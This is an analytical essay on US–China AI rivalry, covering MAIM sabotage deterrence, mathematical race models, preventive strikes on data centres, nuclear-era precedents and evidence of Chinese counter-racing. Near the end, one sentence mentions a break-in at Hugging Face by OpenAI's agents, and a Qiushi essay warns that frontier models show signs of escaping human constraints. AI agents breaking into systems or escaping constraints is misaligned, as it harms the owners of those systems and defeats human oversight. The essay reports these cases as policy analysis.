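Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. For this to work, each state would have to know when its rival was making one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that neither the United States nor China could know this reliably.

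Arnold thinks chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a new algorithm or a way of learning from less data can matter just as much. Progress may also come in bursts that are over before spies can report them. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, so spies have a lot to watch. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, and the rival can't tell which the agent came to do.

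His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. But DeepSeek had published R1's base model, V3, a month earlier, so some of the surprise came from inattention.

The two countries also differ in what they can learn about each other's AI. Arnold thinks Chinese spies probably have an easier job than American spies, because security at American companies is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. However, Americans can download many of the best Chinese models and study them directly.

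Arnold worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence, and set off a campaign of sabotage. He also worries that they might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late to respond. Because a state that misses a real threat could lose its independence, he fears that governments will attack on weak evidence.

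Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals racing to superintelligence would monitor each other poorly and fear sudden breakthroughs whether or not anyone adopted MAIM, and that inspections and agreed warnings would make mistakes less likely. They also say that, by most projections, AI doing research on its own would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

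The reply is a fair defence of MAIM, but AI is still hard to observe. A rival has months to act only if it notices at the start. A company could hand its research over to AI in the data centres it already had, and these might look much the same from outside as before. Hendrycks and Khoja's inspections could help, but only if both governments let the inspectors in.

### The cost of hiding a weapon, and of showing it

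The leader has some control over what its rival sees. Brendan Green and Austin Long study clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their value once the other side knows of them. For example, a method of disabling enemy missiles through a software flaw may stop working as soon as the enemy finds the flaw, whereas a new tank still works after the enemy has seen it.

A leader that hides such a capability can't use it to deter anyone. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, compare this to *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet told anyone about it. Announcing a secret weapon may not deter a rival either, because the rival may not believe the announcement. Proving that the weapon works could show the rival how to defeat it.

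Their best example is the American success in tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept this secret because it feared that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. Then a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviets did make their submarines quieter, and the Americans needed years to recover some of their lost tracking ability. While the secret lasted, the United States had a real advantage that gave Moscow no reason to be more cautious.

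*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when the rival may be unable to counter it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. Washington had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications. But it did not reveal CANOPY WING, an alleged programme for disrupting Soviet military command, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

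A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

An AI company could show its lead by publishing its model's test scores while keeping the training method secret, but even this could spread the technology. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) warns that a rival, and other states too, may respond to a revelation by building the same thing. The danger seems especially great in AI, because learning that something is possible makes it much easier to achieve. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the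 Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

Secrecy also has a military drawback. Holmes (2020) warns in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, that a weapon may perform badly if its owner never practises with it. A leader that hid its best AI from its own armed forces would have the same problem.

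Some strategists would reveal a weapon in order to make the rival respond. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, suggests showing off a technological dead end so that the rival wastes money on it. He also suggests making the rival worry about its nuclear deterrent, so that it spends more on protecting the deterrent and less on conventional forces. The second idea looks reckless when applied to AI, because a government that fears for its deterrent may automate its retaliation.

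### Warnings that speed up a rival

A leader can reveal its progress without meaning to boast. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found serious security holes in widely used software, and that the company was helping defenders fix them. Competitors could also learn from this warning what Anthropic could now do. OpenAI soon expanded its own programme that gives trusted cybersecurity users access to its models, though Ding says it's impossible to tell from public records whether the warning affected OpenAI's schedule.

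In Ding's model, a laboratory finds evidence that its AI is dangerous. Only the laboratory knows whether it has also reached an important milestone. If it issues a warning, defenders can act, but a rival must decide whether to speed up. The warning makes racing look more dangerous, but it also gives the rival more reason to think the laboratory is ahead, and therefore more to gain by speeding up if it can still catch up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from being chased, so they keep quiet more often.

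Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence have reached the milestone, and that a rival will speed up only if it puts the chance at 50% or more. Being chased lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 2 and a less advanced one's by 1. If issuing a warning is worth 1 to a laboratory, before the cost of preparing it, a rival speeds up after 25% of warnings. If a government subsidy raises that value to 2, laboratories issue twice as many warnings and a rival speeds up after 50% of them. Four times as many warnings then set off a chase, although each warning is no better evidence of a lead than before.

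Still, Ding finds that voluntary warnings about dangers lower the overall risk, even though some rivals speed up, if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt everyone. The model is about companies, which can't use military force against one another, but one of its assumptions matters for states too. If the rival can no longer catch up, news of the leader's progress discourages it from racing.

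### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than AI's power. She worries most about a long period before AGI in which governments can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. She would shorten the period by developing AGI quickly, with enough openness for governments to see test results and the scale of training. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how a rival would react to a move such as a blockade.

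Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners. He notes that AI companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but now typically give outside testers a few days to a few weeks. Three leading companies have policies that let them relax their safeguards if others do. He also fears a military "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening.

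Kreps's proposal needs openness as well as speed, but she acknowledges that a race gives states reasons to be secretive, because a state that discloses its progress while its rival doesn't may put itself at a disadvantage. She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and METR's recent measurements fit his timetable better than hers. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short even without hurrying, and hurrying would make little difference to its length.

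### Does knowing the rival's strength make a race safer?

Two mathematical models suggest that the openness Kreps wants could make states more careful or less, depending on what they learn.

In the older one, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

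score = capability − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e measures how hostile the teams are. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

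| Hostility (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest here. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can't tell that it is weak and needs to gamble. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

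s = Δ / e

If this comes to more than 1, the leader takes no risk. With e at 1, a leader 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, while a leader 0.2 ahead runs an 80% risk. Openness therefore lowers the risk when it reveals a wide gap and raises it when the gap is narrow. In the table's last row, where the teams are less hostile, full openness is safer than letting each team know only its own strength.

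The highest score always wins in this model, but real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use the same payoffs for two states but make the chance that the leader wins

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where d is its lead in score and m is how decisive a small lead is. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, it has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners gains a state very little, so both sides stay careful. In an example with very hostile states, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

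Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to become more decisive as the path to a technology becomes clearer. Physicists in several countries published important results on nuclear fission until a bomb began to look feasible, and then American physicists stopped publishing. If AI follows the same pattern, openness would be most useful early on and could become dangerous near the end, when governments would most want to know how advanced their rivals were.

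Both models leave out much of what a state could do. In both, a team's capability is fixed, so it can go faster only by being less careful. It can't buy more chips, steal the leader's AI model or attack the leader's data centres. So the models are better at predicting who will cut back on safety than who will start a crash programme, and they make a large, visible lead look safer than it may be.

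They also disagree with other work on which follower is most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let the follower's knowledge grow over time, so it may catch up. They find that a very hostile follower with a reasonable chance of winning takes the most risk while it is still behind, and that the danger falls if it catches up. A follower that is too weak to win, or only moderately hostile, holds back until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that players who are behind take more risks, but its race was short and simple, and its round-by-round associations don't prove cause and effect.

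China is about three months behind by Raschka's measure, so it still has a chance but is also under pressure. The leader would be tempted to take risks in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a hostile follower would be tempted to do the same in Stafford and colleagues' model.

### Four kinds of lead

How a rival responds also depends on whether the leader can use its advantage at once. A finished cyberweapon may be ready to use, but a better battleship design gives a navy little advantage until the ships are built.

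| | Usable at once | Usable only after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival sees it** | A cyberweapon that the leader has just demonstrated | *Dreadnought*; the first atomic bombs |
| **Rival does not see it** | American tracking of Soviet submarines before the spy ring | A secret weapons project still years from success |

A lead is most likely to provoke counter-racing when the rival can see it but the leader can't yet use it, because the rival then has a reason to race and time to do it. Britain revealed the battleship *Dreadnought*, and the United States revealed the atomic bomb, long before either country had many such weapons. Sputnik gave the Soviet Union no immediate power over the United States in October 1957, but the Americans sped up their own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

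The rival also has to be able to afford the race, and the Soviet Union doubted that it could match Reagan's missile shield.

A visible lead that the leader can use at once gives a rival less time to race. A rival that suddenly learned its nuclear weapons no longer worked would have to make concessions, look for a quick countermeasure or attack with whatever it had left. If the leader used its advantage only to win one dispute, the rival might well start a crash programme afterwards. There is no clear historical example of this.

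If the rival doesn't know about an advantage, it has no reason to race because of it. The leader gains surprise but gives up deterrence, and it may lose the surprise too once it uses the weapon. An advantage that needs years of further work is harder to keep secret. If a rival has a 5% chance of discovering it each month, the chance of discovery is 26% within six months and 71% within two years.

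Discovering a rival's lead doesn't always start a race, however. Stalin knew about the American bomb programme for years, but only Hiroshima made him treat a Soviet bomb as urgent. A demonstration may therefore provoke more counter-racing than a leak.

Most leads in AI are likely to be visible long before the leader can make full use of them. Companies need customers, so they release models and advertise what they can do, and armies take years to reorganise around new technology. The main exceptions are advances that need no new equipment, such as finding missile launchers in existing satellite images. A leader that wants to avoid counter-racing has the most to lose by boasting about superintelligence years before it can use it.

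### False alarms

A rival may race just as hard against a lead that doesn't exist. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev's bluff was meant to make the United States back down, but it helped to produce a real American lead, and by 1965 the United States had more than a thousand of these missiles.

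Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had proved its claims. That seems doubtful, because the United States was much richer and had sped up in response to Sputnik, which was proof of Soviet rocketry.

Mistaken fear also helped start the American atomic bomb program. The United States didn't know how far Germany had got, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

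Governments can make this kind of mistake even when they reason carefully. Suppose a government thinks that failing to answer a real AI lead would be twenty times as bad as paying for a crash programme, and that the programme would prevent the loss. It should then start one whenever it thinks the chance of a real lead is above 5%. If that chance were always just above 5%, about nineteen in twenty programmes would be responses to leads that didn't exist, but the other side would still see each programme and might speed up its own.

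## Would a rival sabotage or attack the leader's AI programme?

A follower that doubts it can catch up, even with a crash programme, may try to slow the leader down instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors based their deterrence theory, MAIM, on this possibility.

### How MAIM would work

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, rather than retaliate afterwards, and this should persuade it not to try.

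Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. AI that only assists human researchers wouldn't count. The threat applies to China as much as to the United States, and a state such as Russia could make it without a strong AI industry.

A rival state's responses could range from spying through covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The state would start with the mildest and escalate only if the leader carried on, so each step would also be a warning about the next.

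Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is believable because AI projects are so vulnerable. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They want governments to keep some of this vulnerability by not fortifying their AI projects too heavily, and to add inspections and regular talks about what would provoke a response. They hope MAIM would last for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

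### Five objections

The fullest criticism is Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Its first objection concerns **red lines**. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves a little at a time, so the leader could keep edging forward without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is such a moment, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

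The second point is better than the first. At OpenAI, agents already complete many research tasks while people set the priorities. If agents came to complete 99% of the tasks, the company could still truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous, because a handful of people would be managing it.

The second objection is that **sabotage might not work**, and that the leader might race even if it probably would. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a leader that gives in to the threat loses its programme, which is also what it would lose in an attack. Suppose success is worth V to the leader, sabotage stops it with probability q, and an attack costs it L on top of the lost programme. If giving in is worth nothing, the leader should race whenever

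(1 − q)V > qL

When L is zero, even a 99% chance of sabotage wouldn't deter the leader, and nor would any other q below 1. When q is 0.8, L has to be more than a quarter of V to deter the leader. Wasted investment and the risk of war both add to L. The threat works better if the rival also offers to hold back, because the leader then gains something by giving in.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a leader determined to race. The leader would have to divert money from research to protection. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn how aggressive it was. This is a good argument for giving warnings, but it means MAIM might only delay a bid for dominance.

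**Recovery** might also be quick, since a company that has the chips can rebuild a data centre in months or move its work to another one. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about chip supplies is the best answer to this objection. But even a fairly short delay could matter. If China is three months behind and sabotage delays the United States by six months, China ends up three months ahead, provided it keeps working at the same pace, and the United States would then have the motive for sabotage.

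The fourth objection is that the leader could **spread its computing** across many sites or put some of it underground. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that protecting everything would take enough time and effort to badly hurt the leader's competitiveness. That is plausible if a few months might decide the race, but less so if the leader starts years ahead. Some supporters of MAIM suggest that states might agree to keep their computing concentrated.

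The last and most serious objection is **escalation**. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja again reply that the race creates the danger with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings at least give both sides a chance to stop.

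They are right about where the danger comes from, but that doesn't make a Chinese threat to bomb American data centres more credible. The United States would readily believe a threat of a small cyberattack, but such an attack might achieve very little. The United States could reasonably doubt that China would risk a nuclear war to do more.

### One estimate of whether MAIM would hold

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks MAIM into three claims about an American bid for superintelligence and gives each a rough probability:

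| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 25%. The result would be 15% if each probability were ten points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher.

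The first two figures imply a 42% chance that China sabotages American AI and delays it by six months. That seems too high, because the attack has to succeed as well as happen, and Delaney gives good reasons for China to hold back. China may think it can copy the leader quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. Attacking another country's civilian AI projects with missiles would also be far outside what governments now consider normal, although they already treat cyberattacks as routine. He adds that China would probably have to limit its own AI too, because sabotaging the United States while racing ahead would invite retaliation.

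### Four things that make an attack more likely

MAIM is a theory about one kind of threat. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND paper, covers preventive attack more generally and sets out a framework for judging when a state would try it. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the framework's four variables.

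The first is the expected shift in power. A state has more reason to attack if it thinks AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if it expects these to come quickly and to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a follower can hope to catch up and has less reason to risk an attack.

The second question is whether an attack would work. If its data centres were destroyed, the leader would still have its researchers and their knowledge, so the attacker might gain only a pause. The value of that pause depends on what the attacker could do in that time.

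The third is how difficult and risky an attack would be, including the risk of retaliation and escalation. The leader can make an attack harder and riskier by spreading out and protecting its data centres, so that an attacker would have to do far more damage to achieve anything.

The fourth is whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. That conflict could be a war or a series of extreme demands once the rival is stronger. Britain didn't fear an American attack after 1945, so the American atomic monopoly gave it no motive to attack.

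An attack becomes likely only when these conditions all hold at once. A government might be certain that AGI will transform the balance of power and still hold back because it thinks an attack would fail or start a general war. This helps explain why Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms.

They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The leader may therefore be more dangerous than the follower. It would already know what AGI could do and might have better weapons because of it, whereas the follower would have to risk war based on a forecast of what AGI could do. A later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

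WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy Proposal", 2026) reports that Jacob Stokes of CNAS has already suggested American strikes on data centres to stop a Chinese breakthrough. He included strikes before China had AGI, though he also wanted the government to weigh the risk of a general war. Stokes is one analyst, and his proposal is not American policy.

The years from 1945 to 1949 are the closest historical test of the monopoly argument, and the United States did not attack. But it had few bombs and expected a long war, whereas a state with AGI might expect a short one.

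### What AI can do and what leaders think it can do

Karl Mueller argues in RAND's 2025 collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. His point applies to all four variables, because each is a belief. A government that believes AI can deliver a disarming strike could go to war to prevent one, even if Fearon is right that AI can't.

Mueller adds that a motive isn't enough to start a war. Many states have feared or hated one another without fighting, because deterrence usually works. To cause a war, AI would have to give leaders a reason to attack and leave them convinced that attacking was a good idea. He thinks a major war between great powers will remain the easiest kind to deter, because the harm it would do is so obvious. Small covert attacks are harder to deter, because the attacker may hope not to be identified.

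Retaliation in kind might not deter these attacks even if the victim did find out. A state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI programme to cripple a better one, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. The leader would have to threaten something worse, and the follower might not believe that the leader would risk a wider war over a damaged data centre.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) offers a little evidence on how beliefs affect decisions. In its exercises, participants advised an imaginary American government during an AI crisis, and those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage favoured a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's framework, but participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of a real war. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General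 Intelligence* argues that preventive attacks should be unlikely if policymakers expect AGI to have limited effects on the battlefield.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage a rival's leaders from taking a great risk to stop a danger they can't measure.

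Mueller advises a leader to avoid overselling AGI's military power when its rival feels insecure. He doubts that the American government could do much about this, because AI companies attract investment by promising enormous change. Clark sees a related difficulty in explaining AI to policymakers. If powerful AI is coming, they need to know about it, but those who believe it is coming are also the most likely to consider an attack.

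### Earlier decisions about rival nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice before. In the early 1960s, the prospect of a Chinese atomic bomb alarmed President Kennedy. In July 1963, he told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

American officials kept studying the question under President Johnson. A State Department paper of April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the danger of an attack. It estimated that an attack might put the known facilities out of operation for perhaps four or five years, and said that there were probably others the United States had not found. That September, Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack,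 and China tested one on 16 October.

The doubts about intelligence were justified. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so they had misunderstood how the programme worked. The fear that conflict was inevitable proved wrong, as President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the bomb was tested.

Israel made the opposite choice in 1981 and bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. It saw Iraq as a deadly enemy, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The attack destroyed the reactor, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it also led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. The Gulf War and international inspections ended that programme, but only after it had made considerable progress. An attack on an AI programme could have a similar effect if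 it persuaded the target country's government to take over private research and hide it.

Attacks on Iran's nuclear programme have escalated from sabotage to bombing. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon recovered. In June 2025, both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the Pentagon estimated that the strikes set the programme back one to two years. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to these American efforts. But Iran couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and years of sabotage did not persuade it to give up enrichment.

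None of these countries had nuclear weapons when its rivals considered attacking it. China did in 1969, when a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack, although its troops had fought Chinese troops on the border that year. Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, this case is a better guide to their situation today than Osirak.

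Data centres can also become targets for other reasons. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. Iran was retaliating in an existing conflict, so the attack is weak evidence that a state would start a war to prevent an AI breakthrough.

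### Should the leader protect its data centres?

MAIM's supporters and some RAND researchers give conflicting advice about how much to protect AI programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a heavily fortified programme would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that the country could avoid disaster whoever reached AGI first.

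Resilience seems the safer policy against ordinary threats such as criminals, terrorists and small covert attacks. A data centre that can survive a power failure doesn't threaten anyone, and Mueller points out that the same is true of many resilience measures. But moving the most advanced research into secret bunkers might lead a rival to conclude that it had to act before the bunkers were ready. Delaney finds some common ground in better methods of verification, which would be useful whether or not a state wanted MAIM to work.

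### Why racing is the likelier response

A follower is much more likely to race than to launch an open attack. Its own AI programme can make it richer even if it never catches up, and it can slow the programme if its fears turn out to be wrong, whereas it can't undo a missile strike. China is also close enough behind American companies to copy much of what they do, and Mueller suggests that it might even be content to let them reach AGI first if it expected to use the technology better.

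Covert sabotage is cheaper than a strike and easier to deny, and a state could combine it with racing. Some sabotage is therefore plausible, even though an open attack remains very unlikely. However, even minor sabotage could start a larger conflict if the victim discovered who was responsible.

The risk of an open attack would rise sharply if the leader suddenly pulled far ahead, the follower could no longer copy or steal the new models, and the follower believed that the leader meant to use its advantage. The risk would also be higher if the two countries were already at war over Taiwan, because fear of starting a war would no longer deter either side from attacking data centres.

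## Has the American lead made China race?

The contest between the United States and China is the only current test of whether a lead in frontier AI provokes counter-racing. By December 2026, the result was mixed. China was competing hard in AI and running something close to a crash programme in chipmaking, but there was no public sign of a national drive for superintelligence. Much of what looked like counter-racing either had begun years earlier or was a response to American export controls.

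### What counter-racing would look like

If China were racing to reach superintelligence, outsiders might expect to see four things:

1. A national project with superintelligence as its goal.
2. The state pooling computing power for that project.
3. Growing secrecy about models and methods.
4. Officials talking about winning.

Official talk is probably the least reliable of the four signs, since Stalin did not boast about his crash programme for an atomic bomb. Even all four together wouldn't prove that the American lead caused China to race, because China might have done the same without it.

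### Is there a national project?

China has had a national AI plan since July 2017, when its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. A second plan, "AI Plus", followed in August 2025 and is mostly about putting AI to use. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Neither plan makes superintelligence a goal.

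In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan describes China as making a different bet on AI from the United States. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Chan attributes the difference to both Beijing's priorities and constraints on the industry. Efficiency is therefore poor evidence of China's aims, because a company short of chips has to be efficient whatever it is trying to build. Adoption is better evidence, because running AI in offices and factories uses chips that could have gone into training a larger model.

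Some Chinese executives have higher ambitions. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes more recent statements. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The post tentatively suggests that Chinese companies are coming to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

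These statements matter because self-improvement is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. But executives also have a reason to impress investors, and "self-training" could mean anything from a model that generates its own practice problems to one that replaces the research staff. Rapley (2026) writes in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that a breakthrough in self-improvement doesn't look imminent in China.

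China could be racing even though it has no national project. The United States doesn't have one either, although a congressional commission called for one in 2024. Private companies built the American lead, and Chinese companies could race in the same way, with cheap loans and electricity from the state.

### Who controls the computing power?

Beijing doesn't appear to be pooling chips to try to build superintelligence. If it were, China's best laboratories should be among the last to run short, but Moonshot, one of them, stopped accepting new subscribers in July because it lacked capacity. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei each have their own data centres, and many Chinese companies rent chips abroad, where Beijing can't easily redirect them.

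The state does influence where companies build data centres. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, which began in 2022, steers them towards western regions with cheap power. China makes so few advanced chips that they must still limit its AI growth more than electricity does, although Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, reports a common view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI's growth.

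Beijing has concentrated on making those chips. In October 2025, the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a list of technologies that began with integrated circuits and did not include AI models. The wording suggests a crash programme, but one aimed at the hardware China lacks.

### Open models and secrecy

Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem set on a race to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all published the weights of leading models in 2026. Zhou presents this openness as a Chinese strength, along with prices that can be less than a tenth of those for comparable American models.

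But a follower gives up less by being open than a leader would. When Moonshot publishes a model that is a few months behind, American companies learn little that is new to them, while Moonshot gains users it doesn't have the chips to serve itself. A Chinese company that overtook the Americans would have much more to hide. Chinese authorities have also shown some signs of caution. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

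### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders talk about winning, and did so before the current contest over large language models. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI would help China win the initiative in global technological competition. Zhou writes that all major countries see AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of future development. Neither describes a single point after which the winner dominates everyone else.

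Beijing objects when Americans talk about AI as a race. In September 2026, Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". Amodei called for slower AI development, but only as slow as American companies could go without losing their lead over China. Chen (2026) reports the Chinese reaction in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages, and a technology analyst said that the United States would not hold back China's progress. All three objected to American efforts to stay ahead, and none suggested that China should stop catching up.

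Chinese publications now discuss superintelligence openly. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for going slowly. Fudan University published a report on the risks, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026). These publications make it harder to assume that Chinese leaders think of superintelligence as science fiction, but they are not evidence that China is trying to build it.

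The most authoritative warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion, which could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version of the warning eleven days later. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

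The essay does not call for a slowdown. It calls for room to experiment, safety limits that nobody may cross, and international cooperation that starts with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. It also blames unnamed "individual countries" for repeated export controls that have damaged trust and made cooperation on military AI harder. In a July commentary on the same website, Zhong Yan (2026) discussed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and wrote more bluntly that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer to such risks. According to Rapley, Beijing similarly holds that Americans are welcome to slow down if they fear their own systems.

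A government that believed the *Qiushi* warning could decide not to start an intelligence explosion, or decide that letting a rival start one alone was even more dangerous. The essay takes neither position, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

### Who says there is a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. They compare the technology industry to earlier lobbies that had inside information and stood to gain from fear of a foreign rival.

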